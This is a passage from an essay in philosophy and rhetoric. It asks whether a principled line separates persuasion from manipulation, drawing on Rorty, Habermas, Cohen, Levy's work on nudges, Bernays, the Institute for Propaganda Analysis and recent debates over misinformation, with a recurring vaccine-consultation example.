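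That concession makes Fish's view less of a threat to the distinction between persuasion and manipulation than it first appears. If judgments made within a context can be objective in the only way that matters, so can the judgment that a salesman manipulated a widow. Fish's argument removes any foundation for that judgment outside all contexts, but people who call the salesman a manipulator were probably not relying on one. A harder problem arises when the people who disagree do not share a context.

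### Rorty on reasons and causes

The philosopher Richard Rorty took up that problem in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). Earlier versions of the relevant chapters appeared in the London Review of Books in 1986 as *The Contingency of Language* and *The Contingency of Community*.

Rorty grants that the world exists independently of us but denies that truth does, because only sentences can be true and sentences belong to languages that people made. Within a language, how the world is often settles which of two sentences is true, such as "the butler did it" or "the doctor did it". It cannot settle the choice between whole vocabularies, such as Aristotle's and Newton's, in that way. Newton's vocabulary makes prediction easier, but Rorty says this does not show that the world "speaks Newtonian".

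Rorty treats reasons in the same way. Within a shared vocabulary, people can usefully distinguish a reason for a belief from a mere cause of it. They start with the obvious contrast between Socratic dialogue and hypnotic suggestion, then work on messier cases such as brainwashing and media hype. Rorty thinks the resulting distinction is "no fuzzier than most", which is close to what many defenders of the line believe.

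Rorty argues that the distinction "begins to lose its utility" when the vocabulary itself changes. A consideration is a reason only by some standard, and a new vocabulary brings new standards. People who keep the old vocabulary attribute the new one's success to fashion or rebellion, while converts attribute their opponents' resistance to prejudice. There are no neutral criteria that both sides could appeal to. Yet Rorty sees no point in calling Christianity, Galilean science and the Enlightenment lapses into irrationality. He concludes that the contrast between rational and irrational persuasion is poorly suited to describing such changes.

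Rorty supports his view with Donald Davidson's account of self-criticism. For example, a man who dislikes his own taste for gossip might avoid his gossiping friends until the taste fades. His reasons for changing come from his other values, not from the taste itself. Most people admire this sort of reform, but it would count as irrational if "rational" meant only consistency with the desires a person is trying to change.

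People probably do sometimes lack neutral criteria, but the argument applies to fewer disputes than it may seem to. The doctor and the practitioner who opposes vaccines both care how many children suffer serious complications, and they disagree about the number. Even on Rorty's account, they can distinguish reasons from mere causes. His argument would apply better to a practitioner who rejected statistics altogether and talked only of the body's natural balance.

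Some standards may remain shared even when a vocabulary changes. Rorty says that Europeans did not decide on the basis of telescopic observations that the earth was not the centre of the universe. But in 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has a full set of phases, which counted against Ptolemy's system by standards Ptolemy's followers accepted. The observation narrowed the choice of systems but did not prove Copernicus right, because Tycho Brahe's earth-centred system predicted the same phases.

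Readers of the London Review of Books raised similar doubts. The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked how one description could be better for prediction than another if none represented the world accurately. Rorty had already written that explaining science's success by its "fitting the world" is like explaining opium's effects by its power to cause sleep. Even so, a father choosing between two accounts of vaccines can prefer the one that better predicts which children fall ill, without a theory of why its predictions are better. Steve Fuller, then editor of the journal *Social Epistemology*, pointed out that sociologists had begun to show which arguments persuade whom during scientific revolutions, and when "clout and capital make a difference". If sociologists can show this, the distinction between argument and clout is still useful for explaining changes of vocabulary.

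### Can a constructivist argue for constructivism?

The thesis that a belief is true only if it has won people over faces a charge of self-refutation. Most people don't accept the thesis, so by its own standard it is false. If it is true anyway, at least one truth does not depend on persuasion. This is a serious problem for anyone who applies the thesis to all claims.

In *Catching Fish With A Petard*, Antal makes a version of this objection to Fish, arguing that Fish's account of how paradigms govern thought cannot establish its own validity. This version is weaker, because failing to prove a theory from within is different from contradicting it. An editorial note introducing the essay compares Fish's position to a system of axioms that can't prove its own axioms, but mathematicians use such systems all the time.

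Rorty avoids the contradiction by not asserting the thesis. In his London Review of Books essay on language, he recommends that people stop using the idea of truth "out there" and see how they get on. He says he has not discovered that there is no such truth. Tartaglia concludes that, to the extent that this strategy makes Rorty consistent, it removes almost all the argumentative force of his position. Leach and Tartaglia report that one of them thinks Rorty seems to offer plenty of good reasons for his pragmatism, but that on closer inspection "they disintegrate".

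Rorty accepts that his method is not argument in the usual sense. He plans to change the subject by making his critics' vocabulary "look bad". Bauerlein (2001) complains that Fish and others do something similar when they explain their opponents' psychology instead of answering their reasons. Likewise, if the father asks about seizures and the doctor tells him why anxious parents ask about them, she has not answered him. Rorty at least says what he is doing, so readers can decide whether to let him change the subject.

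### Imagined audiences and fair conversations

The Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who published *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca in 1958, looked for a position between certainty and merely persuading a crowd. Gaonkar (1993), in *The Revival of Rhetoric, the New Rhetoric, and the Rhetorical Turn*, places them among writers who wanted to expand reason to cover ethics and politics and did not see rhetoric as an alternative to reason.

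Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca classify arguments by the audience they address. They call an argument persuasive if the speaker presents it as valid only for a particular group, and convincing if the speaker presents it as one that every reasonable person would accept. Together, all reasonable people make up what they call the universal audience. This audience never meets, so the speaker has to imagine it, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca admit that each culture and each individual imagines it differently.

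This gives a rough test. If the doctor tells the father that a man of his intelligence will surely see the point, she can't suppose the flattery would move all reasonable people, so she is not trying to convince him in Perelman's sense. The accurate risk figures pass the test. But the practitioner who opposes vaccines may sincerely believe that every reasonable person would accept his figures, so the test rules out some tactics without settling who is right.

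The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas bases the standard on how people talk to each other. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguishes communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get results from each other. Someone acting communicatively claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she means it, and the listener can challenge each claim. Strategic action may be open, as in a threat. When it is hidden, one person pursues a result while letting the other believe they are both trying to reach an understanding. Habermas classes deliberate deception of this kind as manipulation.

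In the 1970s, Habermas also tied truth to argument. He explained it as what people would agree on in ideal conditions, where everyone could speak and only the better argument had any force. He later gave up that theory, but it shows that someone can deny that truth is independent of discussion and still distinguish persuasion from manipulation. To reject that distinction, the skeptic also has to deny that people can tell better conditions for discussion from worse ones.

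Fish objects that people always argue from particular interests and beliefs, and that nobody could step outside them to set up Habermas's ideal conversation. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have reached the ideal, but people can recognise improvements without reaching it. For example, a consultation in which the father may ask questions is better than one in which the doctor talks over him.

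Habermas's distinction is harder to apply when motives are mixed. The doctor wants the father to understand, and she also wants his consent. One way to separate these motives is to ask whether she could tell him openly what she is doing. She could say, "I'm giving you these figures because they bear on your daughter's risk," but saying "I'm giving you the survival rate because it sounds better" might spoil the effect.

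### Rorty's defence of persuasion over force

Rorty said that his disagreements with Habermas were "merely philosophical", and that the two wanted much the same thing in politics. In his London Review of Books essay on community, he writes that "anything goes" in a liberal society when it comes to persuasion rather than force. Poets and revolutionaries may make life harder for other people with words but not with deeds. In his view, a liberal society calls "true" whatever comes out of free and open encounters. He does not argue that truth will win these encounters, because he thinks we have no independent test of what is true or of whether an encounter is free. He offers no neutral proof that such a society is best, and thinks there is none.

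This commitment doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation, because most manipulation uses words. If the contrast is between words and deeds, hypnotic suggestion counts as persuasion, since it is entirely verbal. Yet Rorty had used it as his clear example of changing a belief without giving a reason.

The word "free" causes Rorty a further difficulty. Suppose a company fills a public debate with thousands of invented citizens, and its side wins. Rorty presumably would not want to call the winning view true, but then he has to say that the encounter was not free. He could do so without a theory of truth, by appealing to what his own society already counts as a fair debate. Huetter and Ramberg (2023) describe keeping the conversation going as his overriding norm for philosophical thought. If he extended that norm to politics, he could object that the company was crowding out real people.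 That objection would be quite close to an ordinary complaint about manipulation.

### Post-truth

Scholars of rhetoric have had a practical reason to revisit these questions since 2016, when many commentators described politics as "post-truth" after Donald Trump's election and the British vote to leave the European Union. Bruce McComiskey defined post-truth in 2017 as a state in which language lacks reference to "facts, truth, and realities". The philosopher Lee McIntyre argued in 2018 that postmodernist scholars had contributed to the problem by retreating into the subtlety of their ideas, then being shocked when others used those ideas for purposes the scholars disliked.

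Bengtson (2024), in *The Epistemology of Rhetoric*, reports both views and criticizes his own field. He writes that its theories are habitually designed to question claims to truth and don't explain how to support one claim against its competitors. He wants to keep the criticism of absolute truth and add a way to substantiate claims. His first principle, that all human knowledge comes from a human perspective, can't provide one alone, since it applies equally to an epidemiologist and to someone who invents figures.

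A more direct solution is the epistemic theory of argument, which Aikin (2008) defends in *Three Objections to the Epistemic Theory of Argument Rebutted*. On this theory, a good argument gives reasons of the kind that lead to knowledge. Bengtson is wary of logically oriented theories because he wants argument to include emotion, images and the speaker's character. But an argument can include all of these and still be judged by whether it helps people know things. The doctor's story about the child who nearly died, for example, may teach the father something about the disease. If arguments were judged only by their success, the story would count as better the more it frightened him into agreeing.

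## The argument that all persuasion works partly by non-rational means

Judging an argument by whether it helps people know things may settle what to think of the doctor's figures, and perhaps of her story. But the father also hears her voice, sees her white coat and gets the good news before the bad, and none of these is an argument. The ubiquity argument starts from such extras. A skeptic who uses it can agree, against Gorgias, that reasons differ from other influences, and can agree that the figures are true whatever anyone thinks of them. She claims only that nobody ever persuades by reasons alone, and that this is enough to remove the line. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

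1. All persuasion works partly by non-rational influence, that is, by things such as tone, order and looks that change a mind without being reasons for the change.
2. The only thing that could separate manipulation from persuasion in a principled way is that manipulation works by non-rational influence.
3. A feature that all persuasion has cannot separate manipulation from persuasion.
4. Therefore no principled line separates persuasion from manipulation.

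The argument is valid, but defenders of the line can dispute its first or second premise. Less obviously, they can dispute the third, because two things can share a feature to very different degrees.

### Argument and manner in one act

Cohen makes the best case for the first premise. Philosophers since Austin have distinguished the literal meaning of a sentence from its illocutionary force, which is what a speaker does in saying it, such as warning, promising or pleading. Cohen argues that the meaning doesn't determine the force. When the doctor says "It's up to you," she may be giving the father permission, giving up on him or reproaching him for hesitating. He can tell which only from her tone, her face and what came before, and Cohen thinks nobody can assess these the way they would assess an argument. Different words wouldn't help, because she would have to say those in some manner too.

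Some of this influence is nonverbal. Cohen mentions smiling at a clerk, dressing smartly for a job interview, patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder, and laughing at a friend's joke to show that one is no longer angry. Hardly anyone would call these manipulative in ordinary cases. Cohen thinks that wearing whatever one felt like that morning to an interview would be silly, and possibly disrespectful.

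Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, goes further and describes argument and non-argumentative influence as often "two sides of the same coin". In one of his examples from elsewhere in the book, someone presents a valid formal proof, expecting that the listener will fail to follow it and be too embarrassed to say so. The proof is both an argument and the means of intimidation. The doctor's "over 99.999 %" may work on the father in a similar but more innocent way. The decimal places convey how rare serious complications are, but they also sound scientific, and she can't easily give him the information without creating that impression. Cohen concludes that diagnosing manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion "makes little sense".

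He does not equate manipulation with persuasion. He thinks people tell manipulation apart from ordinary influence by perceiving many features together, not by finding something non-rational. He accepts something close to the first and third premises of the numbered argument and uses them to reject the second. A skeptic who uses his examples still has to show that only non-rational influence could be the basis for a line between persuasion and manipulation.

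The point about language is also weaker than it looks. If the father works out from the doctor's tone that she sincerely means "It's up to you," her tone is evidence of what she meant. It helps him understand her without pushing him toward the vaccine. Cohen allows that a good enough theory of how listeners infer what a speaker is doing might rescue the bypassing account, but he thinks the result would no longer be the account as we know it.

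The first premise is easier to defend using the examples of the smile and the interview clothes. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that dressing up once gives little basis for conclusions about what someone is like from day to day. A suit is some evidence, since it suggests the candidate knows what the occasion requires, but interviewers are presumably more impressed than that evidence warrants. The premise is probably true of nearly all persuasion between people who can see or hear each other, which is close to what the skeptic needs.

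### When some framing is unavoidable

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term "nudge", made a related argument that it is pointless to reject nudges because "some kind of nudge is inevitable". A cafeteria manager, for instance, has to put some food at eye level. Cohen made a similar claim about surgeons, and Scott Gelfand called it the Unavoidability Argument in *The Meta‐Nudge* (2016).

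Gelfand (2022), in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, describes a physician who wears surgical scrubs instead of a plain white coat because she believes this makes patients more likely to agree to surgery. She might also tell them the operation succeeds 85% of the time, knowing that fewer would consent if she said it fails 15% of the time. She has to wear something and describe the odds somehow. Cohen concludes that if she thinks surgery is best for the patient, nobody can criticise her for nudging toward it. Brooks (2013), in *Should We Nudge Informed Consent?*, goes further and says doctors should ask how best to nudge, not whether to.

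Some defenders of nudges infer that a deliberate choice of frame isn't manipulative at all. The example of Jones, who shoves his rival out of a crowded subway car, doesn't quite answer them, because Jones could have kept still, whereas the doctor has to use some wording. In a closer analogy, the train brakes so hard that Jones must step left or right, and he steps left because his rival is standing there, next to the open door. He had to step somewhere, but he is still to blame for choosing that side for that reason.

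The doctor likewise has to choose a wording, but she doesn't have to choose it for its effect on the father. She could follow a standard leaflet or toss a coin. If manipulation must be intentional, as most philosophers think, then making an accidental influence deliberate could turn a harmless effect into manipulation. So even if some accidental influence was unavoidable, that doesn't show that deliberate influence is innocent.

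Gelfand also argues that many supposedly unavoidable nudges are avoidable. He suggests that physicians remove or weaken an undesirable nudge with what he calls a meta-nudge. The doctor might warn the father that people react differently to figures about survival and figures about harm, and then give him both. One set of figures would still come first, but the father would have a better chance of discounting the order.

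The Unavoidability Argument works better as a defence of the doctor's conduct than as a claim about what manipulation is. Choosing the wording by coin toss would not make the father's decision any more his own, since it would sway him just as much as wording chosen by the doctor. *Nudging Immunity* applies similar reasoning to policy. It proposes that schools and day-care centres vaccinate children by default and let parents opt out, so that the policy exploits the same decision biases that often keep vaccination rates down. If inertia already leaves some children unvaccinated, using it to raise vaccination rates may well be justified, but that doesn't settle whether the policy manipulates parents. Cohen himself conceded in *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013) that nudging can improperly exploit cognitive weaknesses.

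### Levy on nudges as reasons

Critics and supporters of nudges usually agree that nudges work by bypassing people's reasoning. The philosopher Neil Levy rejects this assumption in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*. He argues that most nudges are implicit recommendations, and that a recommendation from someone who knows the subject gives people a reason to follow it. An employee who finds one pension plan already ticked on a form may infer that the form's designer thought the plan suited most people. Levy draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who objects in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* to justifying nudges by people's supposed lack of rationality.

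Framing effects look irrational because people choose differently when they hear the same facts in different words. Levy replies that people also choose differently when somebody recommends an option, and nobody considers that irrational. In a study he discusses, 54% of lung specialists said they would order a CT scan for a patient with certain symptoms. In another group, who were told that someone had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the symptoms were the same. Levy points out that another doctor's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one.

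Levy admits that people sometimes respond to a recommendation that nobody has made. For example, candidates at the top of a ballot gain a small advantage even where officials draw the order by lot. He describes this as a misfire by a mechanism that normally responds to reasons, and notes that the effect is much stronger among voters who know little about the candidates.

On this view, the father learns from the survival wording that the doctor considers the vaccine safe, and from "we have to do some shots" that she considers it routine. Both are true, and he has good reason to care what she thinks. Levy's argument therefore supports the doctor, but it weakens the first premise of the skeptic's ubiquity argument, because much of what looked like non-rational influence turns out to consist of reasons. Levy also still distinguishes good influence from bad, since he holds that badly chosen defaults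 and frames give people bad reasons and so undermine their autonomy much as lies do. He could say this of the practitioner who opposes vaccines and uses the loss wording, although the practitioner would reply that his implicit recommendation is the sound one.

Levy's account has trouble with listeners who already know what the speaker recommends. If the doctor has told the father plainly that she advises the vaccine, her wording adds little, except perhaps a hint of how strongly she advises it. If the wording moves him much further, he is probably counting the same advice twice. The wording should also lose its force if he learns that a computer picked it at random, since it would then convey no one's recommendation. If it still swayed him, it would be hard to say that he was responding to testimony.

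Levy can call these cases misfires too, but someone who knows when a mechanism misfires can exploit it. Listeners can also be manipulated while reasoning well. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well under a nudge, and that designers can exploit this by relying on people to guide themselves toward the designers' ends.

### Where the ubiquity argument slips

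Even if the first premise survives Levy's challenge, and some non-rational influence is present whenever anyone persuades anyone, it doesn't follow that this influence decides the outcome. The doctor has to speak loudly enough for the father to hear her, but her volume is not a reason to vaccinate, and it would help her equally if she were advising against the vaccine. Her warmth may work in the same way, by getting him to listen to figures that then convince him. One test is whether he would have refused the vaccine if she had been just as warm but the figures had been alarming. If so, the figures decided the outcome.

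In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy calls influences of this sort "nudges to reason". An example is arranging for people to hear evidence from a source they won't immediately dismiss. He considers the objection that this still plays on non-rational parts of the mind, since evidence has the same weight whoever presents it. The nudge does work this way, but it leads people to give the evidence the weight it deserves.

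In other cases the manner of speaking does seem to decide the outcome. *Nudging toward vaccination*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of two ways to raise HPV vaccination in 30 American clinics. Announcing the vaccination increased uptake compared with usual care, while holding an open conversation about it made no significant difference. The format presumably changed the decision for some families, though Levy could say that the announcement worked as a recommendation.

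Critics of the announcing style object that parents may give in without being convinced. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* reports a warning from Leask and colleagues that the style could damage trust and encourage "acquiescence". This objection makes sense only if convincing parents differs from getting them to acquiesce. A skeptic would have to show that every consultation merely gets parents to acquiesce, and the fact that every consultation involves tone isn't enough to show this.

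The argument also depends on treating non-rational influence as irrational. The common definition of manipulation as influence that "bypasses or subverts" reason combines two ideas that Cohen separates. Influence that bypasses reasoning doesn't engage it, while influence that subverts reasoning engages it and makes it work badly. Smiling at a clerk may bypass his reasoning, but it needn't lead him into a mistake. Nearly all the examples that support the first premise are harmless in this way, so they give no evidence that persuasion always makes people reason worse.

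The doctor's story may help the father better weigh a danger he had already accepted as a number, by making it more vivid. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry has a similar example in graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which are not obviously manipulative even when they give people no new information. But the story may instead leave the father believing that one unvaccinated child in ten dies of the disease. A defender can accept the first premise in full and draw the line between these two effects, as Noggle does when he asks whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade someone's decision-making. That would make the second premise false. Cohen rejects Noggle's account too, arguing that one person can manipulate another without causing any mistake, and can deliberately cause a mistake without manipulating anyone. But the mere presence of non-rational influence in all persuasion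 isn't enough to refute Noggle's account.

Finally, impure cases can still differ from one another even if there are no pure ones. All drinking water contains something besides water, yet people can tell a clean well from a polluted one by what is in it and how much. Suppose that in one consultation the doctor gives the figures warmly, answers the father's question about seizures and suggests that he think it over for a week. In another, she tells only the story, in tears, as the clinic is closing, and brushes his question aside. Both consultations mix reasons with other influences, but the second leaves him with far less that he can assess. The third premise fails because it concerns only whether non-rational influence is present, not how much there is or what it does.

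The skeptic can reply that polluted water makes people ill whatever they think of it, while nobody has established how much a persuader can rely on tears before the influence becomes manipulative. This objection is better than the original argument. Cohen reports Sunstein's working definition, on which influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection, and he observes that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms. If those norms differ between communities, people may agree that the second consultation was more manipulative than the first and still disagree about whether either counts as manipulation. But that disagreement is about where to draw the line on a scale, and the ubiquity argument was supposed to show that there was nothing to measure.

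### Permission for everything or suspicion of everything

Even if the ubiquity argument were sound, it wouldn't establish how people should behave. If persuasion and manipulation are the same, both could be as innocent as people think persuasion is, or as suspect as they think manipulation is.

Cohen keeps the concept of manipulation, but he shows how someone might argue for the permissive reading. Cohen (2025) holds that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so, and that it acts as a "lubricant" of social frictions. He argues in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) that treating people as rational can involve soft power, so manipulating someone need not be disrespectful. He writes in *On Manipulation in Politics* (2025) that some kinds of political manipulation are "not bad or wrong at all".

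The suspicious reading combines the first premise with a strict moral view. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry considers one such view, that every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation and that manipulation is always wrong. Rational persuasion would then be the only legitimate influence, a conclusion the entry calls radical and says few would accept. If nobody ever persuades by reasons alone, it also follows that there is no legitimate way to change anyone's mind.

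Cohen opens his book with an ordinary morning's worth of what he calls manipulations. Someone brushes their teeth with toothpaste that contains a whitener only to make it look cleansing, opens charity letters with pitiful photographs, tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, and gives a grouchy landlord a big smile. One reader may decide that the toothpaste is as harmless as the smile, while another may start to distrust the smile.

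The premises of the ubiquity argument describe how persuasion works, so they do not show which of these reactions is right. The doctor could cite them to excuse anything she did to get the father's consent, and a father who later regretted consenting could cite them to argue that no consent is ever valid. Either would need to add a moral premise about which influences are acceptable. A premise that allowed the doctor's warmth but ruled out her tears at closing time would bring back a distinction much like the one the skeptic denies.

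## The argument that the boundary is political

Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, for example that a doctor's warmth is but her tears at closing time are not. The political argument starts from who usually decides, such as a ministry that calls its opponents' campaign manipulation or misinformation but not its own. On this view, these words, like "propaganda" before them, are applied only to persuasion that the speaker or people with power dislike.

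The argument that the boundary is political combines three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that people readily accuse their opponents of manipulation but seldom apply the word to themselves. A stronger claim is that powerful institutions set the standards for what counts as manipulation, so even someone who applied those standards fairly would favour the institutions. The most radical claim is that the standards have no basis in fact, and only this one rules out a real difference between persuasion and manipulation. Skeptics sometimes treat partisan use of the word, which is easy to document, as if it proved the radical claim.

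The boundary is also political in a less interesting sense. Noggle observes that if "political" covers every use of power, and power covers every way of getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, then all manipulation is political. The classic definition of power he quotes, from the political scientist Robert Dahl, also includes rational persuasion, so all rational persuasion is political too. Manipulation and rational persuasion can still differ even if both are forms of power.

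### Bernays's defence of propaganda

Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations in the United States, wanted to rid the word "propaganda" of its bad reputation. Bernays (1928) begins *Propaganda* by calling the "conscious and intelligent manipulation" of mass habits and opinions an important part of democratic society. He argues that nobody can test every soap before buying one, or study the data behind every public question, so people let others narrow their choices. He counted four of the eight important stories on the front page of the New York Times on the day he was writing as propaganda, including a State Department release about China, and saw nothing sinister in them.

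Bernays reprints a complaint from Scientific American about partisan use of the word "propaganda." The magazine said that people take one group's argument for a course of action as a plain statement of truth, but call another group's argument against it propaganda. It blamed the First World War for turning a respectable word, which once referred to a body of cardinals in charge of foreign missions, into an insult.

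Both the magazine and Bernays distinguished good propaganda from bad. The magazine condemned people who spread what they know to be lies, or who aim at effects they know to be against the common good. Bernays wrote that propaganda is good or bad depending on "the merit of the cause urged, and the correctness of the information published". Opponents disagree about the merit of the cause, so each side can use that part of his test to approve of its own campaigns. But the correctness of the information doesn't depend on who publishes it. For example, an advertisement that says a soap kills germs is incorrect if the soap doesn't kill them.

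### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis

In 1937 the department-store owner Edward Filene and Clyde Miller, who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, planned an organisation to help Americans resist propaganda. The first volume of its bulletin (Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1938) defined propaganda broadly, as any expression or action deliberately designed to influence others toward predetermined ends. The Institute promised to teach readers how to think rather than what to think.

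The Institute's best-known lesson was Miller's list of seven devices. Name calling attaches a bad label, such as "Red", so that people reject something without examining the evidence. Glittering generalities use words like "freedom" to win approval in the same way. Transfer borrows the prestige of something people revere, as when a cartoonist draws Uncle Sam disapproving of unemployment relief. A testimonial is an endorsement. A politician uses the "plain folks" device by getting apple pie from the kitchen cupboard in front of reporters. Card stacking covers lies, omissions and half-truths, and the band wagon device tells people that everybody is doing it. Students at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) cites an estimate that a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's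 approach within a few years.

The list is more even-handed than a political critic might expect. The Institute pointed out that the conservative Hearst newspapers called Communists bad names and that the Communist Daily Worker did the same to conservatives. But finding one of the devices in a message doesn't show that anything is wrong with the message. If the doctor tells the father that she vaccinated her own children, she is using the testimonial device, but her statement may be decent evidence of what she believes about the risks.

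The Institute therefore needed a second test to separate good propaganda from bad. It asked whether a message conformed to "American principles of democracy", which it took to include both joining organisations to promote better working standards and being free from oppression based on theories of superiority. Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, argues from the Institute's archives that the founders built their own politics into this test without acknowledging it. Collective bargaining had gained legal protection only two years earlier, and most Black Americans in the South still could not vote, so plainly not all Americans accepted these principles.

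The letters Bauer quotes are awkward for the Institute. Filene told Miller that he would give less money if the project was largely "scientific" rather than real propaganda against the pressure groups he opposed. The historian Charles Beard, a board member, wanted the reports to be "as colorless as a telephone book". Miller hoped that a careful start would lead conservative readers to accept later analyses that might otherwise cause "unfavorable emotional reactions". Bauer notes that this left no room for the possibility that those readers might have reasons to disagree. Meanwhile the American Mercury, a magazine hostile to President Roosevelt, was exposing his New Deal propaganda and accused Filene of helping to spread it.

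Bauer also applies the seven devices to the Institute, treating its talk of "bad propaganda" as name calling and its appeals to science as transfer. This is fair, but it works only because the devices describe something that an unsympathetic reader can find in the Institute's prose. The archives support the claims about partisan use and slanted standards, but Bauer's use of the devices counts against the radical claim.

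Bernays attacked the Institute in his newsletter in the autumn of 1937. He called it an error to think that absolute truth can be separated from special pleading as simply as wheat from chaff. Bauer takes him to believe that there is no truth outside persuasion, but in this passage Bernays denies only that the separation is simple. Miller replied by asking who knows what absolute truth is, and then named the eminent scholars on his board. Bauer identifies this use of the scholars' names as another case of transfer.

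### How propaganda research became communication research

Political pressure affected what the Institute studied as well as how it judged. In February 1939 the psychologist Hadley Cantril, its first president, warned Miller that critics thought the Institute analysed only reactionary propaganda, and suggested issues on New Deal, union or Communist propaganda. The Institute published one on Communists a month later. Another board member, Leonard Doob, had tried to stop publication, fearing the issue would help a congressional committee that liked to identify liberals with Communists.

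As war approached, the Institute's practice of examining British as well as German propaganda came to look dangerous. Sproule quotes the columnist Max Lerner's complaint that the Institute was producing a "nation of amateur detectives". The Institute suspended publication in January 1942, saying that opponents of the war effort might misuse its analyses, but Miller wrote in a letter about the closure that it had run out of money.

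By then a rival approach had acquired a new name, "communication research". Sproule's earlier history (1987) described how it displaced the study of propaganda. Pooley draws on that history in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (2023) and reports that nobody used the new label for a field before 1939. After Germany invaded Poland, the Rockefeller Foundation assembled social scientists, including Cantril, to plan how to counter German propaganda and raise American support for joining the war if that became necessary. They deliberately adopted the label as an alternative to "propaganda studies". In a private 1940 report, they called for research to identify how leaders could "secure consent" from the public.

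The renaming of propaganda is probably the best historical case for the political critic. Scholars who had warned the public about mass persuasion began helping the government to carry it out, under a name with no bad associations. But Sproule and Pooley can tell this story only because "propaganda" described a real activity, which they recognise under either name.

Sproule's second reason why the old distinction faded is that researchers had begun to measure how far messages changed attitudes, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether a message was education or propaganda. This resembles Gorgias's view of speech, though the researchers reached it through their choice of method rather than by argument. Because their method ignored the difference between education and propaganda, it can't show that the difference is unreal.

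### Foucault and Gearhart on power

The philosopher Michel Foucault gave the claim about standards its most influential form. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he argued that prisons, schools and hospitals produce knowledge about people by watching, examining and recording them, and that this knowledge makes people easier to govern. He later said that each society has its own "regime of truth", which includes the kinds of statement it accepts as true and the people it authorises to make them. The father trusts the doctor's figures over the practitioner's partly because a medical board and a university back her. That is a good reason to examine those institutions, but a history of how they gained their authority can't show that the figures are wrong. The philosopher Nancy Fraser complained in 1981 that Foucault also gave no reason why people should resist domination, and a critic who objects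 to the ministry's use of "misinformation" needs one.

Sally Miller Gearhart, an American feminist scholar of rhetoric, objected to persuasion itself. In her essay "The Womanization of Rhetoric" (1979), she wrote that "any intent to persuade is an act of violence". She was attacking a discipline, built largely by men, that treated changing other people as its normal purpose. If she was right, persuaders draw the contrast between persuasion and manipulation in their own favour, and the doctor and the practitioner both do violence to the father.

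In 1995 Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin proposed an alternative called invitational rhetoric, in which the speaker offers her view and tries to make the listener feel safe, respected and free to choose. She doesn't aim to change him, though he may change anyway. They did not think it suited every situation. Dana Cloud and Nina Lozano-Reich objected in 2009 that inviting people to understand each other assumes an equality that oppressed groups usually lack.

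This approach still draws a line, but moves it to between trying to change someone and inviting him to understand. The new line would also put the doctor who gives accurate figures in the hope of consent in the same category as one who invents them, although the difference matters a great deal to the father. And Gearhart was presumably trying to change her colleagues' minds, but few of them would have called that an assault.

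### The dispute over misinformation

Ribeiro and Zelizer, in *Media and Propaganda in an Age of Disinformation*, argue that "disinformation", "misinformation" and "fake news" have recently replaced the term "propaganda" without capturing what is old and what is new in the campaigns these terms describe. Researchers commonly define misinformation as false or misleading information, and disinformation as misinformation that people spread knowing it is false.

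The philosopher Dan Williams argued in 2024 that defining misinformation poses a dilemma. If it means only clear falsehoods, such as invented news stories, most people in Western democracies see little of it. If it also includes true information that misleads by selection or framing, it is everywhere, including in respectable newspapers and research. To judge that a true report misleads, someone has to decide what context the audience needed, which is often what people disagree about. Williams concludes that there can't be a neutral science of misleading content.

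A study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, published in Science the same year, gives some support to both halves of the dilemma. They estimated how Facebook posts affected Americans' willingness to take a Covid vaccine. Posts that raised doubts about vaccines without being flagged by fact-checkers reduced willingness 46 times as much in total as flagged posts did, mainly because far more people saw the unflagged ones. One widely seen example was a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy" doctor who had died two weeks after his vaccination. It was the kind of true story that the practitioner might tell the father, and it left readers to guess whether the vaccine had caused the death.

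The political scientist Joseph Uscinski and his co-author Ryden Butler made a related criticism of the people who apply such labels. They argued in "The Epistemology of Fact Checking" (2013) that fact-checkers choose which statements to examine without a clear method, and sometimes rate predictions and claims about causes as if the facts were already settled. Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that separate fact-checking organisations mostly reached the same verdicts when they checked the same claims. Chloe Lim found in 2018 that two leading fact-checkers agreed well on plain truths and falsehoods but less well on statements in between. One would expect Lim's result if the facts settle some claims but fact-checkers need judgment for others.

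Joshua Habgood-Coote makes a narrower argument in "Stop talking about fake news!" (2019). He argues that "fake news" has no stable meaning, that politicians use it as a weapon, and that we don't need it because English already has words such as "lie", "false" and "unreliable". His advice to drop the term supports only the claim about partisan use, since it assumes that people can use those older words accurately.

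Ullrich Ecker, Sander van der Linden, Stephan Lewandowsky and their colleagues answered the critics in two 2024 articles. In Nature, they argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than the critics allow. In "Liars know they are lying", they argued that people can often tell disinformation from honest disagreement by comparing what speakers say in public with what they say in private or under oath. Tobacco companies, for example, publicly disputed dangers that their own scientists had accepted. This is a good answer to the claim that the labels have no factual basis. It helps less with the newspaper headline, because the Tribune wasn't lying or hiding anything.

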